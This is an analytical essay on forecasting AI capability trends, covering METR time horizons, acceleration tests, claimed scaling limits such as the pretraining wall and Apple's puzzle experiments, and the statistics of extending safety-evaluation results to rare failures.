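If the horizon started at 12 hours in early February 2026 and first doubled in 131 days, the faster curve would become infinite in September 2029. After 288 days it would reach 61 hours, compared with 55 hours for an ordinary exponential. Measurements as uncertain as METR's couldn't distinguish the two. The faster curve would be more than four times as high as the exponential after two years, and more than 400 times as high after three.

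The blogger titotal objected in June 2025 that the model's authors had little evidence for this shape and had built in the assumption that the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date. The authors' main argument is conceptual: an AI that could do everything people can do would succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, which an exponential never reaches. They also expect each doubling to need fewer new skills. Going from one-year to two-year projects, for example, may be easier than going from one-day to two-day projects. Cotra similarly suggests that long projects break down into shorter ones. These are reasons to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but they don't establish when, and the 10% figure came from the authors' judgment.

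The published curve soon exceeded the measurements. A commenter in tdo's thread pointed out in August 2025 that the faster-than-exponential line reached 4 hours at the end of that year for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. The slope used earlier to convert between the two horizons puts Opus 4.5's 80% horizon at about half an hour in November and GPT-6 Astra's at about 4 hours. On that rough conversion, models reached the line's level for the end of 2025 most of a year late. Naam compared the scenario with companies' internal data and found a much larger gap, with 80% horizons in the data more than 100 times shorter than the scenario's.

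The scenario was therefore too high on level, though its authors were right that growth would speed up.

### Trend age as a guide

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander argued that people who predict a plateau usually place it too early. United Nations forecasters repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, but the rates kept falling. Year after year, energy forecasters expected additions of solar power to level off, but the additions kept growing. Alexander ranks the paper by Ge and colleagues first in his list of such errors.

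Alexander thinks the best forecast comes from understanding the process behind a trend. For example, an engineer could have worked out the top speed of a ramjet, and an epidemiologist can estimate how many people are left to infect. When nobody understands the process, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

The reasoning is that an observer probably isn't looking at a trend during the first or last sliver of its life. If the trend has lasted a years and the observer's moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in its life, then

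chance that it ends within r years = r/(a + r)

Alexander dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, which makes a equal to 7. The formula then gives the trend an even chance of lasting another seven years and a 22% chance of ending within two. It also gives a 5% chance that the trend ends within about four months and a 5% chance that it lasts more than 133 years. This wide range fairly reflects how uncertain a forecast based only on age is.

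The rule has three weaknesses when applied to AI:

- The answer depends on what counts as the trend. If the relevant trend is the faster growth that came with reasoning models, it began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 and was about 1.7 years old in May 2026. The chance that it ends within two years is then 54%. The seven-month doubling time had arguably ended already, because growth sped up.
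- People don't ask about trends at random moments. They ask when growth has become dramatic or expensive, which may be late in its life. In 1960 the hyperbolic growth of population had lasted nearly two thousand years, so the rule would have given it a 1% chance of ending within twenty. It ended within twenty.
- Forecasters do know something about the process. They can look at orders for chips, plans for data centres and the companies' finances, and these should soon count for more than the trend's age.

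Alexander accepts the last point and asks anyone who predicts an early plateau to give their model of those inputs. This is reasonable, but it applies equally to anyone who predicts ten more years of growth. Without such a model, a trend's age is still a better guide to how much longer it will last than the feeling that it has gone on long enough.

### Testing for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves by how well they predicted later models. It used four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola. (On a logarithmic scale, a straight line means exponential growth in the horizon itself.)

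For each measure, the team fitted every curve to the models released up to a certain date, predicted the results of models from the following months, then moved the date forward by one model and repeated this. It ranked the curves mainly by their average error within six months. The team also dropped each observation in turn and checked whether the ranking changed, to see whether the top curve's position depended on a single model.

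Other curves did better than a single straight line on three of the four measures. A pair of straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times steeper for reasoning models. Several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the current growth rate precisely.

Two straight lines imply a regime boundary in 2024 followed by steady growth at the new rate, while a hyperbola implies that growth will keep speeding up. The two-line fit also benefits from hindsight. Nobody fitting curves in early 2024 could have known that reasoning models were coming, so this fit explains the past data better than it would have predicted them.

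WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't trained for much. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, so the evidence for faster progress elsewhere is weaker.

#### AI research as an input to AI progress

When METR began its chart, AI systems contributed too little to AI research to affect the trend. By late 2026 this neglected contribution had probably become important. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on about 15 interviews and a review of internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company on this work.

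Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including all developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

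METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If growth is 1.9 times its old rate, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and growth without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the METR team was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

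Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The speed-up is clearest on well-specified tasks. The 80% figure is a guess by people who saw the evidence, so it deserves more weight than an outsider's guess but less than a measurement.

If better models speed up research and faster research produces better models, growth can become faster than exponential. Whether it does depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. If the difficulty rises as fast as the speed of research, the two cancel and growth stays exponential. Either way, a curve fitted to the years before AI did much of the research leaves out AI's contribution to research, which now matters.

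### How forecast error grows

J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond measured how quickly such forecasts go wrong in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). They took historical data on 53 technologies, mostly costs that had fallen exponentially, and repeatedly made forecasts from part of the record and checked them against the rest. They treated each technology as following a steady trend on a logarithmic scale, with random shocks every year. In the simplest version of their model, the typical error in the logarithm is

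K × √(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a year's shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of years of data behind the trend. The first term comes from future shocks, which partly cancel, so their combined effect grows only as the square root of time. The second term comes from error in the estimated slope. That error never cancels, and it dominates once τ is larger than m.

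Here is the typical error if an ordinary year's shock moves the quantity by a factor of 1.5:

| Years ahead | Trend fitted to 7 years | Trend fitted to 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 1.6 |
| 2 | Factor of 1.9 | Factor of 2.3 |
| 4 | Factor of 2.8 | Factor of 4.1 |

(The shock size is an assumption for illustration and doesn't come from METR's data.)

Fitting the trend to only recent models therefore makes the forecast less accurate, especially further into the future. Excluding older models is still worthwhile if they belong to a different regime, because the formula assumes a constant underlying growth rate. In AI, that rate seems to have changed at least once since 2024, so the errors in the table are minimums.

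### A worked forecast from February to November 2026

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in early February 2026, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. METR's update of 20 November came 288 days later. The forecast for that date is 12 hours × 2^(288/T), where T is the doubling time in days:

| Doubling time | Doublings in 288 days | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 213 days (7 months) | 1.35 | 31 hours |
| 131 days (4.3 months) | 2.20 | 55 hours |
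| 110 days (3.6 months) | 2.62 | 74 hours |

The measured result for GPT-6 Astra is about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. It lies between the two slower forecasts and implies a doubling time of about 166 days (5.5 months), which at first seems to contradict METR's own figure of 3.6 months.

Part of the difference comes from the dates, because METR plots each model by its release date and Astra came out before the update. If Astra came out two months before the update, the gap between the two models is 228 days, and the same two horizons give a doubling time of 131 days.

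The starting point affects the forecast even more. The interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so a doubling time of 131 days gives a forecast of 24 to 303 hours. That is a twelvefold range, whereas the choice of doubling time changes the forecast by a factor of only 2.4. Leaving out the tasks METR had published lowered Opus 4.6's estimated horizon to about 7 hours, and growth from there to 40 hours in 288 days implies a doubling time of 116 days. METR also measured the two models on different suites.

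One measured result therefore can't show which doubling time was right. A line through many models on the same suite is much better evidence than the slope between two uncertain points. A forecaster should start from that line's value in February rather than the latest model's own estimate, which may be high or low by chance.

Cotra's published forecasts for the end of 2026 show that even someone close to the data found the pace hard to judge. In January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, the trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and gave a 20% chance of more than about 40. In March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she guessed over 100 hours. The horizon in November was 40 hours, at the top of her first range. A doubling time of 110 days would add only about 12 hours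 by the end of the year. Her second forecast was therefore probably too high, unless a model that METR has yet to measure is far ahead of Astra.

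## Deciding whether a plateau is a regime boundary or a real limit

Sooner or later a trend levels off. Once a forecaster has checked that the measurement isn't the cause, the next thing to work out is whether progress can resume. Four tests help, in this order:

1. Does the plateau move when researchers change something they had held fixed? If it does, it is a regime boundary. If it doesn't, they may simply have changed the wrong thing.
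2. Do different methods stop at the same value? Agreement suggests a common cause, though methods that share their data or hardware may stop together for that reason alone.
3. Is there a derivation of the bound, and what does it assume? A real limit has to cover methods that nobody has tried yet, and only an argument can do that. Each assumption is a possible way around the bound.
4. Does the bound apply to the quantity that matters, or only to a proxy?

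One successful change is enough to refute a claimed limit, but no number of failed attempts can prove one.

Plateaus are easy to find in proxies such as reported parameter counts. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), these counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years. But the leading laboratories have stopped publishing theirs, and training compute has kept rising.

### Chip clock speeds after 2005

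In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published a rule for shrinking transistors. If engineers divide a transistor's dimensions and voltage by k, the current also falls by a factor of k, so the power (voltage times current) falls by k². The area falls by k² too, so the chip gives off the same heat per square millimetre. Each transistor also switches k times as fast. Halving the dimensions and voltage therefore gave four times as many transistors in the same area, at twice the speed, with no extra heat.

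The rule left out leakage, the current that flows through a transistor when it is off. Leakage depends exponentially on the threshold voltage, the voltage at which the transistor turns on. At room temperature, lowering the threshold by 60 to 100 millivolts, depending on the transistor, raises leakage about tenfold. Leakage was negligible while thresholds were high, but by about 2005 it accounted for a large share of the power chips used. Engineers could no longer lower the voltage in step with transistor size, and faster chips would have overheated.

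The clock speed of Intel's desktop processors rose from 33 megahertz in 1990 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, a 115-fold increase. Twenty years later, the fastest ran at 6.2 gigahertz, only 1.6 times the 2004 speed.

This plateau meets the first three tests fairly well as a limit on clock speed. Changes in materials and transistor shape moved it only a little, and rival manufacturers stopped at similar speeds. The 60-millivolt minimum, which is part of the explanation, can also be derived from the thermal energy of electrons. It applies to any transistor that works by raising and lowering a barrier that electrons cross with that energy.

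But most users wanted calculations per second, and clock speed was only a proxy for that. Nvidia's 8800 GTX graphics chip of 2006 had 128 small processors running at 1.35 gigahertz. Its H100 of 2022 had 16,896 running at about 2 gigahertz. The clock speed rose by less than 50%, while the number of ordinary 32-bit operations per second rose about 190-fold. Adding processors worked because graphics and neural networks divide into many calculations that can run at the same time. Programs whose steps must run one after another gained far less.

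*MIT Technology Review Says Computing's Easy Gains Are Ending* (2026), a news summary of the magazine's article, lists Dennard's rule among several computing trends that have ended or slowed. The magazine argues that these trends describe engineered systems and are not laws of physics.

### The pretraining wall of late 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In a talk that December, he said the reason was that computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on.

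Until then, developers had used little reinforcement learning compared with pretraining. When OpenAI used much more of it, capability rose past the plateau. Its o1 and o3 models scored much higher than GPT-4o on the capabilities index, although their pretraining loss was almost the same. The first evidence against a general wall was OpenAI's preview of o1, released in September 2024, two months before the reports of a wall.

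Pretraining had not stopped working either. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5, which improved on GPT-4o in loss and index score, though at a much higher price. The company's pretraining loss also fell much faster starting in February 2026, unless changes in measurement explain the difference.

Sutskever was describing a boundary of one recipe, and he told Reuters that researchers were looking for the next thing to scale. Commentators who took this to mean that AI progress was ending had much weaker evidence. They could point to one company's disappointing model and a shortage of text that limited only one way of improving a model, but they had no derivation of a limit on progress.

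### Apple's puzzle experiments

Researchers soon predicted a limit for reasoning models too. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested these models on puzzles whose difficulty can be raised one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another pair's agent unless their own agent is present.

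The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each could write up to 64,000 tokens in most of the tests, and the team analysed 25 attempts per puzzle size. They found that:

- Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around 8 disks, or 255 moves. On River Crossing, Claude failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.
- Near the collapse, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.
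- Giving the models the solution algorithm didn't help. They failed at about the same size.

Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

#### Output length and unsolvable puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing, was the best-known reply. It pointed out that the River Crossing tests with six or more pairs, on which the models had scored zero, had no solution because the boat held only three people.

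Lawsen also argued that the models had cut their answers short. One model had written that it was stopping to avoid making its answer too long. When asked for a program that prints the solution, several models wrote a correct one for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, in under 5,000 tokens. There were few trials, though, and programs for this famous puzzle are common in training data.

The output limit can't explain the collapse by itself. At about 10 tokens per move, listing 255 moves takes about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the allowance. Lawsen calculated that the models would reach the limit only at 12 or 13 disks, and acknowledged that they had failed well before that.

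*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable versions of River Crossing. The model reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It also had little trouble with a two-person boat, the size Apple had used in the three-pair test. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work. The 11-move failure was therefore specific to the models Apple had tested.

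In one Tower of Hanoi test, the model had to give only a few moves at a time, so no single answer was long, but it still began to fail at around 8 disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth endlessly. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) let models make each move in an interactive version of the puzzle and see the result, but their performance collapsed no later.

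#### Small errors over many moves

As in the ten-step task, suppose a model gets each move right with the same probability, independently of the others. One more disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the success rate. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of puzzles with 8 disks. That corresponds to 99.3% accuracy per move, and gives:

| Disks | Moves | Expected success rate |
|---|---|---|
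| 5 | 31 | 81% |
| 6 | 63 | 66% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

A small, constant error rate therefore produces what looks like a collapse. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested a similar idea by asking models for the first moves of a 10-disk puzzle, with the disks labelled in random order so that the models couldn't recite a memorized solution. Accuracy collapsed as before, and a model of accumulating random errors fitted the curve.

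This also explains why asking for a few moves at a time didn't help. The puzzle still had the same number of moves, and nothing corrected the mistakes.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) added error correction. Its system treats every move as a separate task, asks for several independent answers, and takes a vote. It completed a 20-disk puzzle, which takes just over a million moves, without a mistake. A model that errs on 1% of moves would make about 10,000 mistakes in a million moves. If it voted nine times on each move and its errors were independent, the majority would be wrong about once in 80 million moves, so the whole run would succeed about 99% of the time.

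Errors aren't fully independent, and voting can't fix a move that the model usually gets wrong. A related weakness is that a model that sees only the current position has no record of earlier steps to help it recover from a mistake, so *LEAD* (2026) compares ways of dividing up long runs.

The puzzle plateau clearly fails the first test, because error correction moved it from 8 disks to at least 20. The implied argument that success must shrink exponentially with length assumes that nothing corrects errors. Apple's result still supports a narrower claim, that reasoning models of mid-2025 couldn't reliably carry out a long procedure in a single pass, even when they had the instructions. The constant-error model also doesn't explain all the data. Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10, and nobody has fully explained why the models wrote less as the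 puzzles got harder. The million-step run also supplied the strategy, so it shows reliable execution but is little evidence about the ability to find a plan.

### Ceilings and speed in reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning carried progress past the 2024 plateau, its own ceiling matters. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time to study how results improve with this kind of training. They fitted the curve

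R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed on held-out problems, R₀ is its value at the start, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling that R approaches. C_mid is the compute needed to get halfway there, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Separating A from the other two constants matters because a recipe that learns quickly may have a low ceiling. Here are two invented recipes, both with R₀ = 20% and B = 1:

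| Compute (GPU-hours) | Ceiling 50%, halfway at 1,000 | Ceiling 60%, halfway at 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35% | 30% |
| 4,000 | 44% | 43% |
| 16,000 | 48% | 54% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 59% |

A developer who compared the recipes at 1,000 GPU-hours would choose the wrong one for a long run.

In the experiments, calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61, far more than the uncertainty of about 0.02 between repeated runs. Precision matters because the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities. Changing the loss function also moved the ceiling, as did larger batches, larger models and more room for reasoning. Other choices, such as how to normalize rewards or average the loss over tokens, mainly changed the speed.

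Khatri's team combined the best choices into one recipe and ran it for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted the second half well. That is good evidence for extrapolating a stable run by a factor of two, but not much further. The fitted ceiling, A, applies only to one recipe, model and set of problems. For example, a ceiling of 0.52 was not the limit of reinforcement learning, because rounding errors in a single layer had lowered it.

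Another proposed ceiling comes from the base model. Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce, because base models solve as many problems as their reasoning versions when given enough attempts. But this ceiling depends on the task. Shojaee and colleagues found the same result on one set of mathematics problems, but on puzzles of medium difficulty the reasoning models kept an advantage at equal compute.

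Work from 2026 derives a limit of a different kind. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, analyses a simple model in which some problems are inherently less predictable than others. The learner makes k attempts at each problem and succeeds if any of them is right. The failure rate falls as

k^(−b), where b is the smaller of β and γ(N)

Here γ(N) grows as the learner trains on more examples N, and β depends only on how many very hard problems there are. While γ(N) is below β, more training makes extra attempts more effective. If the exponent b rises from 0.5 to 1, making 100 times as many attempts cuts failures by a factor of 100 instead of 10. Once γ(N) passes β, more training no longer steepens the curve, and Levi advises making more attempts instead.

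This derivation limits the rate of improvement but not the eventual success rate, since failures keep falling as k grows. Training also continues to lower the failure rate by a constant factor after b stops rising. The result assumes a linear learner and a perfect checker that recognizes every right answer. Simulations and two tests with real data showed the predicted pattern. A perfect checker is a reasonable assumption for mathematics with computer-checked proofs, but not for choosing a research direction, where the benefit of repeated attempts would end sooner.

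### Candidate real limits

Several proposed limits on scaling have numerical estimates:

| Candidate | Estimate | Main assumption | Ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.7 to 1.8 nats per token for Chinchilla's data | Same text, tokenizer and context | Longer context; goals other than predicting text |
| Public human text | About 300 trillion tokens | Models learn mainly from public text | Other media, private data, generated data, better learning methods |
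| Power | Runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 | Grid and power plants grow roughly as planned | On-site power, several sites, more efficient chips |
| Chip production | Runs of about 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 | Packaging and memory output grow roughly as planned | More factories, better chips |
| Communication delay | About 10³¹ FLOP in three months | Limited batch sizes, usual model shapes | Larger batches, shallower models, longer runs |
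| Heat from erasing bits | Nearly a million times below today's energy use | Ordinary, irreversible logic | Reversible logic |

#### Irreducible loss

A model's average loss can't fall below the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the text is given what came before. The average loss equals this entropy plus a penalty for any difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones, and the penalty can't be negative.

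The fitted irreducible loss, E, is only an estimate of the text's entropy, and it has shifted when researchers corrected the Chinchilla fit and when they changed weight decay. The entropy itself falls if the model sees more of the preceding text. Loss is also only a proxy for capability, since models with equal loss can differ greatly in what they can do.

#### The stock of human text

*Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the stock of public human text, adjusted for quality and repeated passes, at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It projected that developers would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Data Stewards' *AI Summer Data Winter* cites the same dates and warns that AI may be nearing a "structural ceiling".

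How soon the text runs out depends on how many tokens developers use per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens are enough for a model with 15 trillion parameters, which takes 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP to train. The over-trained model in the worked record used 1,875 tokens per parameter, and at that ratio the text runs out at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so the shortage is close for developers who over-train heavily and further off for others.

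Stanford HAI reports that synthetic data, meaning text generated by models, still isn't replacing real data in pretraining, so it can't yet make up for a shortage of real text. Reinforcement learning already offers a way around that shortage, because the model produces its own attempts and needs only problems and a way to check its answers. Real text is finite, but it is an input to one method, pretraining, so running out of it would be a regime boundary rather than a real limit.

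#### Power and chips

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI produced the estimates for power and chips in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024). For comparison, a one-gigawatt data centre full of H100 chips could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. (This assumes 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, and 40% of the chip's top speed at 16-bit precision.)

Developers are already straining these supplies. *MIT Technology Review Says Computing's Easy Gains Are Ending* reports that six of the largest cloud companies are on track to spend more than $700 billion on computing infrastructure in 2026 and are adding capacity faster than the grid can supply power. Public opposition is another constraint. US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that November, according to Constantin (2026) in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running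 out of road*.

Both estimates describe how much compute a developer could assemble by 2030, so they indicate a limit on the speed of scaling rather than its final extent. They still matter a great deal for forecasts tied to a specific date, because slower growth in compute would flatten the trend.

#### Communication delay

A large training run can use more chips to process each batch of text faster, but it must process the batches one after another, because each starts from the parameters the last one produced. Within a batch, the calculation passes through the model's layers in order and then back again. These steps take some minimum time no matter how many chips the run uses.

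Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10³¹ FLOP in 90 days, using 20 tokens per parameter. The model needs about 5.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens. At 4 million tokens per batch, the run has 1.4 billion batches and 5.4 milliseconds for each. If the model has 100 layers, and each batch passes through every layer once forward and once backward, each pass through a layer gets 27 microseconds. Chips must exchange data several times in each layer, and an exchange between machines takes several microseconds, so almost no time remains for arithmetic.

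In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) found that at about 10²⁸ FLOP, chips start to spend much of their time waiting, and that at about 10³¹, three-month runs become infeasible. They also described ways past these limits, including larger batches. With batches ten times as large, the developer in the example would have 54 milliseconds for each batch. Nobody knows how large batches can get before extra text stops improving each adjustment. The speed of light sets a real limit on communication, but the 10³¹ figure depends mostly on training methods.

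#### Thermodynamics

In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. This is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. *MIT Technology Review Says Computing's Easy Gains Are Ending* puts the energy use of today's chips at less than a million times this minimum. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per 16-bit operation, which is roughly 250,000 times the minimum if each operation erases about 1,000 bits.

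Landauer's bound comes closer to a real limit than anything else in the table. It follows from thermodynamics, and its one important assumption is that the computer erases information. Reversible logic avoids erasing information in principle, but nobody has built a competitive computer that way.

Conventional chips will probably stop improving much earlier. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that chips that use today's standard circuits could become only about 200 times more energy-efficient. Someone forecasting the next ten years should use the factor of 200 and treat it as a regime boundary.

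### The case that scaling is near its limits

The best argument that scaling is nearly over is that improvement now takes too many resources to continue. Coveney and Succi (2025) make this argument in *The wall confronting large language models*, and it doesn't depend on scaling having hit a wall. They define a wall as the point where extra resources make results worse, and describe scaling as "wall-free, for now".

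One argument is based on the exponents in Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 paper. If error is proportional to resources raised to the power −0.1, cutting error tenfold takes 10¹⁰ times the resources. With the 2020 exponent for compute, −0.05, it takes 10²⁰ times. Monte Carlo simulation, a random sampling method that scientists consider slow to converge, needs only 100 times the resources for the same reduction. By the same reasoning, if the amount of data doubled every year, the useful information would double only once in ten years.

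Coveney and Succi add two reasons why the exponents might stay low. The first is that neural networks turn well-behaved random inputs into outputs with frequent extreme values, which take far more data to estimate accurately. The second is that large datasets must contain many meaningless correlations simply because they are large, as Calude and Longo proved. Coveney and Succi cite GPT-4.5 as evidence of poor returns, since it cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o and brought no substantial gain in mathematics or science. They doubt that agents would avoid the problem, because agents consist of the same models.

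The other half of the case comes from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which publishes an expert report every five years. In *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, Smith (2026) writes that the November 2026 report finds scaling is running into shortages of data and compute. Constantin reports that the panel considers new high-quality data scarce and compute for frontier models too expensive. Together, the two arguments are that each improvement needs many times more resources, and that those resources are becoming harder to buy.

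Coveney and Succi's arithmetic needs correcting before the tests can apply, because their formula has no floor and treats the whole loss as error. A tenfold cut would take Chinchilla's loss from 1.94 to 0.19, far below the entropy of the text, so no amount of compute could achieve it. Only the loss above the floor can fall. With the corrected Chinchilla constants and the best split between parameters and data, that part falls with compute C as C^(−0.18), so cutting it tenfold takes about 400,000 times the compute.

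This factor is much smaller than 10²⁰, but it still supports their main point. Multiplying 10²⁶ FLOP by it gives 4 × 10³¹ FLOP, which is beyond every hardware estimate in the table, so scaling up today's recipe is unlikely to remove 90% of the remaining loss.

#### Changing what was fixed

Coveney and Succi illustrate a wall by calculating the slope of a curve. Smaller steps make the answer more accurate until rounding errors take over and make it worse. The answer starts to get worse at a step of about 10⁻³ with 7-digit numbers and about 10⁻⁶ with 16-digit numbers. Their example is a regime boundary because the wall moves with the number of digits, which is the neglected variable.

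GPT-4.5 likewise showed poor returns to pretraining at a fixed amount of reinforcement learning, and o3 beat it despite having a higher loss.

#### The derivation

Neither of Coveney and Succi's reasons gives a value for the exponent. They call the first a "likely candidate mechanism" and say the outcome depends heavily on details. Calude and Longo's theorem shows that meaningless correlations exist in large datasets, but it doesn't show that a model will rely on them when predicting new text. A derivation of the low exponents would also have to show that another architecture or kind of data couldn't raise them. In experiments by Lovelace and colleagues, filtering the data alone raised the exponent for parameters.

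#### The proxy

Coveney and Succi acknowledge that loss isn't a true measure of error, that zero loss may not be desirable, and that loss is an even weaker guide for reasoning models. These points undermine the conclusion that scientific reliability is out of reach. Between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's loss fell by only 16%, while the index score rose by 49 points. By late 2026 the AI100 panel counted mathematics among the fields AI was transforming, though Coveney and Succi had found no substantial gains there a year earlier.

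Scientists need correct answers, and some ways of getting them take fewer resources than lowering the loss. In the million-step puzzle, voting removed the errors without changing the model. Coveney and Succi themselves suggest a similar approach, in which language models propose ideas for other components to check.

#### What remains of the case

The AI100 panel describes a regime boundary. It expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for reasoning to take over from scale. Smith reports that the panel thinks the next five years would be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continued. The boundary may be less sharp than the panel suggests, given how fast OpenAI's pretraining loss fell in 2026.

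Pretraining does have diminishing returns, however, and getting past earlier plateaus doesn't guarantee getting past the next one. Reinforcement learning also has ceilings, and repeated attempts help only where someone can check the answers. A convincing case for a general limit would need several of these curves to flatten at once, on tasks where scores are still below the maximum, while developers could still change the data, the model and the training method. For tasks that a program can check, the evidence in late 2026 points away from a general limit. For tasks that need judgment, where METR found models weaker but improving, there is too little evidence to decide.

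## Extending the results of safety evaluations

Developers and regulators extrapolate whenever they rely on a safety test, even if nobody fits a curve. The result comes from a limited number of questions put to one version of a model under artificial conditions, but people may apply it to far more use than the test covered, to a model trained harder towards the same goal, to newer models, or to real deployment. Each extension neglects a different variable, so a result can be reliable for one extension but useless for another.

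### Rare failures in heavy use

Suppose a developer asks a model 1,000 risky questions and gets no harmful answers. If the model's true failure rate were 0.3%, this would still happen about 5% of the time, so at the usual 95% confidence level the test rules out only rates above 0.3% (three divided by the number of questions). A model with a 0.3% failure rate would give about 3,000 harmful answers to a million similar questions.

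*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information from the same questions by measuring how likely each one is to produce a failure. It defines the elicitation probability of a query (an input to the model) as the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If a model refuses a request 9,999 times in 10,000 and complies once, the elicitation probability is 0.01%. The paper estimates this probability by sampling many answers or, with less computation, by using the probability the model assigns to one particular harmful answer.

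Most of the risk often comes from the few most dangerous queries. The method therefore uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the worst flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, and proceed as follows:

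1. Convert each test query's elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores and note what fraction of all queries score at least as high as each one.
3. Fit a straight line to the scores and the logarithms of those fractions.
4. Extend the line to smaller fractions, such as one query in 100,000.

The straight line is equivalent to a power law,

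−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

where Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds, and c and k are fitted constants.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the most dangerous query has a probability of one in 10,000. (The real method would use ten points rather than these two.) Between the two points, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. The power law implies that it falls by another third for every further factor of ten:

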